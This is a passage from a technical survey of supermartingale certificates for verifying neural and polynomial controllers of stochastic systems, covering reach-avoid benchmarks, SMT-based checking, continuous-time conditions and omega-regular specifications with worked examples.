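Badings and colleagues tested each improvement alone, both together, and a baseline with neither, to separate their effects. The baseline is their own implementation of Žikelić's method. They used his three tasks, a harder layout of the linear system in which unsafe strips lie between the start and the target, and two tasks with three state variables. They ran each setting ten times with different random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes per run. The table lists the highest probability for which at least eight runs succeeded, with the average time.

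| Task | Baseline | Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear 2D system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.99% (545 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear 2D system, harder layout | failed | failed | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Inverted pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 90% (191 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99% (391 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
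| Triple integrator (3D) | failed at 90% | 90% (1,208 s) | 99.9999% (1,197 s) | 99.9999% (454 s) |
| Planar robot (3D) | failed | failed | failed | 99.99% (400 s) |

Most of the gain comes from the logarithm. With both improvements, the pendulum takes 77 seconds at 80% and 137 seconds at 99.9999%, although the allowed failure probability is 200,000 times smaller at 99.9999%. The better Lipschitz bounds matter most on the harder layout and the planar robot, where the logarithm alone isn't enough.

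Žikelić's method can do better with more time than the baseline column shows. His group reported 92.1% for the pendulum, still far below 99.9999%, but it allowed up to three hours per run and did not require eight successes out of ten.

The method also depends less on the initial policy than Žikelić's repair experiments might suggest. Badings and colleagues started from policies trained with four other reinforcement learning algorithms and could verify most of them at 99.9999%. But no single choice of training settings worked for every policy. One choice failed for several pendulum policies, and another worked for those but failed for some of the longest-trained policies on two other tasks.

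Badings and colleagues took the RASM definition, the learner-verifier loop and the learning rates from Žikelić's group. For most two-dimensional tasks, they also kept the group's split of the noise into 144 cells. They dropped the loss term that penalizes Lipschitz constants because it no longer helped much, and the term that pulls the lowest point of V into the target because it made results worse at high probabilities. Žikelić referred the audience of his December 2025 talk to their paper.

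Neither improvement removes the dependence on dimension. Halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by 16 in four. The linear system starts with about 90,000 cells, and each needs bounds for 144 noise cells, or about 13 million in all before any refinement. For a four-variable drone model, the count starts at nearly 200 million, even with cells three times as wide. The method verified 99.99% on this model within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

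Badings and colleagues suggest, but did not test, dropping the Lipschitz margin and instead propagating whole cells through the dynamics and both networks. This requires piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics, similar to the bounds computed by the verifiers for deterministic systems in the first section. Each check would be tighter, but the verifier would still have to cover the state space with cells.

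### Checking with an SMT solver

In *Learning Probabilistic Termination Proofs*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy fit a neural ranking supermartingale to sampled runs of a program that makes random choices. They then check it without cells, using an SMT solver to search for a state where the decrease condition fails. The loop is the same as in the deterministic case, except that the formula contains an expected value.

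A solver can't integrate over random disturbances, so someone has to write the expected value as an explicit expression first. This is easy when the disturbance has few possible values. For the integer walk, the expected value is 0.75·V(x − 1) + 0.25·V(x + 1). With continuous noise, the difficulty depends on the form of V. For a quadratic V, the mean and variance of the noise are enough to calculate the expected value, as with x²/4 + 1 in the first section. There is rarely such an expression for a network with several layers.

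When the expected value of V after one step can be written as an exact expression, the solver needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a margin, and the state space can be infinite. For V(x) = x on the integer walk, that expected value is x − 0.5, so the solver only has to confirm that x − 0.5 is at most x − ε for some positive ε. This one check covers infinitely many states, which no finite grid of small cells could do.

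In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), Abate, Edwards and colleagues extended the approach from termination to probabilities, and from programs to stochastic dynamical systems. They bound the probability that a process ever meets some condition, such as a failed assertion in a program. Their certificate is in effect the stochastic barrier function from the first section, scaled to be at least 1 wherever the condition holds. The maximal inequality then bounds the probability by V(x₀), the certificate's value at the initial state. In Žikelić's method the user fixes p before training, whereas Abate and colleagues tighten the bound during training, so the user doesn't have to guess how high a guarantee the system allows.

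Badings and colleagues conclude that SMT solving does not scale to large networks, and that grids and branch and bound do not scale to many state variables. The deterministic tests in the first section support the conclusion about SMT solving, since dReal ran out of time on a three-layer barrier network. Most of Badings's certificates also have three layers, with 128 neurons each, and their conditions add an expected value.

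### Certificates in continuous time

All these certificates describe systems that move in discrete steps. A real vehicle moves continuously, and a proof about the steps doesn't rule out the vehicle briefly entering the unsafe set between them. Giacobbe, Grigory Neustroev and Anna Lukina have extended neural supermartingales to continuous time.

The standard model in this setting is a stochastic differential equation,

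dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW,

where f is the direction of motion under the policy, W is Brownian motion (the continuous counterpart of a random walk) and g determines how strongly it pushes the system in each state. By Itô's formula, the expected rate of change of V is

∇V(x)·f(x) + ½ · trace(g(x)ᵀ ∇²V(x) g(x)),

where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the deterministic condition from the first section, and the second is the effect of the noise. For dx = −x dt + dW and V(x) = x², the rate is −2x² + 1. V falls on average when x is more than about 0.71 away from 0, and closer in the noise dominates, as it did in the discrete example.

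Checking this condition requires no noise cells, because the noise enters only through g and the curvature of V. But V must be twice differentiable, which rules out ordinary ReLU networks, and the verifier has to bound the network's second derivatives as well as its output. The guarantee also depends on the disturbances behaving like Brownian motion, whereas the discrete-time method works with any known distribution on a bounded set. If the verifier splits the state space into boxes, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

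## Certificates for requirements on infinite behaviour

A reach-avoid task ends once the system enters its target, but other tasks never end. For example, a patrol robot should keep returning to its charging station, and a heating system should bring a room to the right temperature and then hold it there. No finite part of a run is enough to determine whether the system meets such a requirement.

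Omega-regular specifications are the requirements on infinite behaviour that a finite automaton can express. They include reaching a target, avoiding an unsafe set, visiting a region infinitely often, and eventually staying in a region forever. They also include combinations of these, such as the requirement that a room's temperature never exceeds 310 kelvin and that, if the room gets cold infinitely often, it also gets hot infinitely often.

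### Turning a specification into visits

The automaton reads the system's state at each step and records what matters for the specification. For "reach 0 at least once", it needs two states, *waiting* and *done*. It moves to *done* when the system hits 0 and never leaves. The system therefore reaches 0 if and only if the automaton is in *done* infinitely often, which lets us express a requirement about one event as one about repeated visits.

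Combining the system's state with the automaton's state gives a larger stochastic dynamical system, called the product. Certificates for omega-regular specifications are functions on the product's states, so they can assign different numbers to the same physical state depending on what has happened so far.

Streett pairs are a standard way to state the requirement on the product. A run satisfies the pair (A, B) if it visits the set A only finitely often or the set B infinitely often. The pair requires infinitely many visits to a region R when A contains every state and B is R. It requires the system to eventually stay in R when A is everything outside R and B is empty. Every omega-regular specification has a deterministic automaton with a finite list of Streett pairs, and a run must satisfy every pair.

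### Streett supermartingales

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, gave the first supermartingale certificate for the whole class. A Streett supermartingale for the pair (A, B) is a function V ≥ 0 that, for some fixed ε > 0 and M > 0, meets three conditions on its expected value after one step:

- It is at most V(x) − ε if x is in A but not in B.
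- It is at most V(x) + M if x is in B.
- It is at most V(x) if x is in neither set.

Visits to A decrease V, and only visits to B can increase it. Since V can't fall below zero, a run can't keep visiting A unless it also keeps visiting B.

The proof uses a theorem by Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund about nonnegative random processes that satisfy

E[Vₜ₊₁ | the past] ≤ Vₜ − Uₜ + Wₜ,

where Uₜ and Wₜ are also nonnegative. With probability 1, either the sum of all the Uₜ is finite or the sum of all the Wₜ is infinite. Here Uₜ equals ε whenever the system is in A but not in B, and Wₜ equals M whenever it is in B. A finite sum of Uₜ means finitely many visits to A outside B, and an infinite sum of Wₜ means infinitely many visits to B. One or the other must happen, so the run satisfies the pair.

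Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a process that starts at 0 and makes a single random choice, either counting up through the positive integers or counting down through the odd negative ones, each with probability 1/2. The requirement is that the process visits even numbers infinitely often or eventually stays negative. Every run does one of the two, but each outcome has probability only 1/2, so older certificates, which proved one or the other with probability 1, fail. If A is the set of nonnegative numbers and B the set of even numbers, the function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even numbers is a Streett supermartingale. Its value falls by 1 when the process leaves a positive odd number, rises by 1 when it leaves an even number, and stays constant on the negative side.

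The theorem covers only specifications that hold with probability 1. If a system has any chance of getting stuck where it violates the specification, it has no Streett supermartingale.

None of the algorithms in this section trains a neural network. Abate and colleagues choose a template for V, a polynomial of fixed degree with unknown coefficients, and can do the same for the controller and for a set that contains all reachable states. The coefficients must then satisfy certain inequalities at every state. Whether such coefficients exist is decidable for polynomials, but the general procedure is practical only for small problems. When the templates and dynamics are linear, Farkas' lemma replaces the condition "at every state" with constraints on a finite set of additional unknowns, and an SMT solver can search for all the unknowns at once. The algorithm is relatively complete, meaning that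 it will find a certificate of the chosen form if one exists. If none exists, the system may still meet the specification.

Their implementation uses linear templates and solved 11 small benchmarks in under 30 seconds each. One benchmark models a room that loses heat to surroundings at 280 kelvin and has random temperature fluctuations. The solver took about four seconds to find a linear heating rule and a proof that, with probability 1, the temperature eventually stays between 292 and 298 kelvin.

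### Probabilities below 1

*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik, Žikelić et al., 2025) extended such proofs to a chosen probability p. It uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits a set of accepting states infinitely often. This acceptance condition is simpler than a list of Streett pairs, but the automaton sometimes has a choice of moves. For "eventually stay in R", it has to guess when the system has entered R for good. If it guesses too early and the system leaves R again, the automaton moves to a state from which it can never accept.

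The certificate consists of a safety function S and a liveness function L on the product. Leaving out some technical details, they must meet these conditions:

1. S is at most η at every initial state, for some η ≤ 0.
2. S is at least 0 at every rejecting state.
3. Wherever S ≤ 0, S falls in expectation by at least some ε > 0 per step, and its change in one step always lies in an interval of length M.
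4. L is nonnegative. Wherever S ≤ 0, L falls in expectation by at least a fixed amount per step outside the accepting states, and rises by at most a fixed amount inside them.

S bounds the chance of ever leaving the set where S is negative. While the system stays in that set, L forces it to keep visiting accepting states, for the same reason as a Streett supermartingale. The system therefore meets the specification with probability at least p for any

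p ≤ 1 − exp(8ηε/M²).

The exponential comes from condition 3. Because S changes by a bounded amount and decreases on average, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, implies that exp(8εS/M²) is a supermartingale. This supermartingale starts at or below exp(8εη/M²) and is at least 1 once S reaches 0, so the maximal inequality gives the bound. S is on a logarithmic scale, like the logRASMs in the previous section.

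Henzinger and colleagues require each state to have one automaton move that satisfies the conditions on both functions, S and L. Without this requirement, S could meet its conditions only if the automaton never guessed, and L only if it guessed at once. An automaton that never guesses can't reach a rejecting state, and one that guesses at once can accept, but no single run would have both properties.

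Their running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and at each step adds a number drawn uniformly from −2 to 1. If the walk passes 100, it stops for good. The specification requires the walk to visit the region x ≤ 0 infinitely often. The automaton for this specification is deterministic and moves to *visited* whenever x ≤ 0 and to *waiting* otherwise.

Try S = x − 100. At the start, S is at most −97, so η = −97. The average step is −0.5, so ε = 0.5, and the steps span an interval of length M = 3. The exponent is

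8 · (−97) · 0.5 / 9 ≈ −43.1,

which bounds the failure probability at about 2·10⁻¹⁹. For L, take x + 3 while the automaton is waiting and 0 after a visit. In *waiting*, the previous state was above 0, so x is at least −2 and L is positive. L falls by at least 0.5 per step on average there, and after a visit it rises by at most 3.5.

The solver found a different safety function, 5x/16 − 9, whose failure bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. This is low enough to meet the 99.99% probability that Henzinger and colleagues certified in each of their experiments. They tested six specifications on this walk and five on a version where the noise pushes upwards and the method must also find a controller. All the certificates were linear, and running times on a laptop ranged from 0.35 to 172 seconds.

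The slowest specification was to reach x ≤ 0 and also to reach x ≤ 100. Any run that reaches x ≤ 0 has also reached x ≤ 100, so this is equivalent to reaching x ≤ 0 alone. The search took 0.35 seconds for the simpler specification and almost 500 times as long for the more complicated one. Henzinger and colleagues report that even the best solvers struggled, and they plan to try learning the certificates.

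Condition 3 would make this certificate hard to use in neural control. S has to fall by ε on average at every step while the system stays in the safe set, so if the system is to stay there forever, S must have no lowest value. This works for the random walk, which can drift towards minus infinity. But on the closed and bounded state spaces of Žikelić's neural methods, a continuous S always has a lowest value, so the certificate can't prove any probability above zero. A neural version would need a safety function that is allowed to stay level.

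### Two papers at the same conference

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) uses a safety function of that kind. Its certificate has a set I and a stochastic barrier function V₀, which never rises in expectation inside I and is at least 1 outside it. The system therefore stays in I forever with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀). Streett supermartingales, one for each Streett pair, then prove that the specification holds with probability 1 if the system stays in I, so overall it holds with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀).

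For example, a gambler wins one euro with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49, and stops when ruined. If the gambler starts with 10 euros, the probability of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 0.6703. To prove a lower bound on it, we choose a ceiling y and let I be the set of amounts x below y. Inside I, the function y − x is nonnegative and falls by 0.02 per step on average, so the gambler eventually either is ruined or reaches y. The best V₀ is the exact probability of reaching y before ruin. With this V₀, the certified probability of ruin is about 0.62 for y = 50, 0.66 for y = 100 and 0.6702 for y = 200.

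Both papers claim the first supermartingale certificate for omega-regular specifications with probabilities below 1. Abate's group posted its preprint in April 2025, a month before Henzinger and colleagues posted theirs, and the two papers appear consecutively in the proceedings of the conference Computer Aided Verification. Henzinger and colleagues cite the 2024 paper on Streett supermartingales but not the April preprint. The groups most likely worked independently at the same time, and a month's difference between preprints is a weak basis for priority. Both papers also build on older ideas, including stochastic invariants, which are sets that a system is unlikely to leave. Chatterjee, Petr Novotný and Žikelić used them in 2017 to prove that programs terminate.

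The exponential bound lets Henzinger and colleagues certify a probability of 99.99% with linear functions. Abate and colleagues need a V₀ that rises steeply, and in one of their examples the bounds tighten as the degree of the polynomial increases from 2 to 5. Abate and colleagues use a deterministic automaton, so they have no moves to coordinate. They also obtain upper bounds by certifying the opposite specification. If the gambler starts with 50 euros, they show that the probability of eventually staying at 100 or more without ever dropping below 10 is between 0.80 and 0.81.

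Abate and colleagues also prove that a suitable set I always exists. Along a run, the probability of eventual success given the current state converges to 1 if the run succeeds and to 0 if it fails. Successful runs therefore rarely pass through states where this probability is very small. Removing those states leaves a set I in which the system stays forever with a probability as close as desired to the true probability of success.

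The ideal V₀ in this argument gives the probability of leaving I from each state. In reinforcement learning, this would be a value function, the expected total reward from each state, with a reward of 1 for leaving I. An exactly computed value function would be a certificate, but a learned approximation usually isn't, because the exact function's expected change inside I is zero and a small error can make that change positive.

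### Which systems have a certificate

Even when such an I exists, the specification may hold with probability 1 inside I without a Streett supermartingale to prove it. Kura and Unno (2026) show this in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, first posted in December 2025, using a program with no randomness. It counts down from n to 0, increases n by 1 and starts again, so it begins a new countdown infinitely often. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall by ε at each step of a countdown and could rise by at most M between countdowns. As the countdowns get longer, the total fall would eventually exceed the starting value plus the total rise, so the supermartingale would have to become negative, which its definition does not allow.

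Kura and Unno solve this by dropping the limit M on how far V can rise in B. Dropping it makes no difference if V is continuous and the state space is closed and bounded, as it usually is in neural control, because V then has a maximum and can never rise by more than that.

Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), with co-authors in Birmingham, study a harder case, the lending casino. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin, but may borrow without limit. While the gambler is in debt, the coin favours the casino. They ask whether the gambler will eventually stay in debt forever.

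With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and never gets out. A fair game always leads to debt eventually. If the casino wins 55% of the tosses during debt, a gambler who owes one dollar gets back to zero with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. Each time the gambler falls into debt, the chance of never getting out is therefore about 18%.

To prove it, a Streett supermartingale would have to fall by ε on average at every step when the gambler is solvent. As with an RSM, this would make the expected time to reach debt finite, but in a fair game that time is infinite, so no such function exists. Abate and Ichtchenko remark that the certificates in four earlier works fail here for this reason: the 2024 paper on Streett supermartingales, both 2025 papers, and a 2016 paper on recurrence by Chakarov, Yuen-Lam Voronin and Sankaranarayanan. Two of these are by Abate's group.

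In the casino, debt is an absorbing region. In general, an absorbing region J for a pair (A, B) is a set outside A from which the probability of returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1. Abate and Ichtchenko split the proof into three parts:

- The system stays in I forever with at least the required probability.
- Each J is absorbing.
- From every state in I, the system reaches B, J or the outside of I with probability 1.

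Suppose a run stays in I and visits B only finitely often. It must then visit J infinitely often. At each visit to J, it has at least a fixed positive chance of never returning to A, so with probability 1 it visits A only finitely often and therefore satisfies the pair.

The split works on any state space, including continuous ones. If a specification holds with positive probability, suitable sets can prove a bound as close to that probability as desired, and for probability 1 the bound is exact. The first two parts also have complete certificates on any state space. For the third part, Abate and Ichtchenko use existing certificates that remain valid when the expected arrival time is infinite, but these are known to be complete only on countable state spaces, such as the integers. In the casino, the gambler's wealth plus one is such a certificate. While the gambler is solvent, it never rises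 on average and has a 50% chance of falling by one at each step.

It therefore remains open whether every continuous system in neural control that meets an omega-regular specification has a certificate made of ordinary real-valued functions. Kura and Unno's certificate is complete for specifications that hold with probability 1, even on continuous spaces, but it assigns a probability distribution to each state, and no algorithm for finding such a certificate is known. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency part-funded Abate and Ichtchenko's work through its Safeguarded AI programme.
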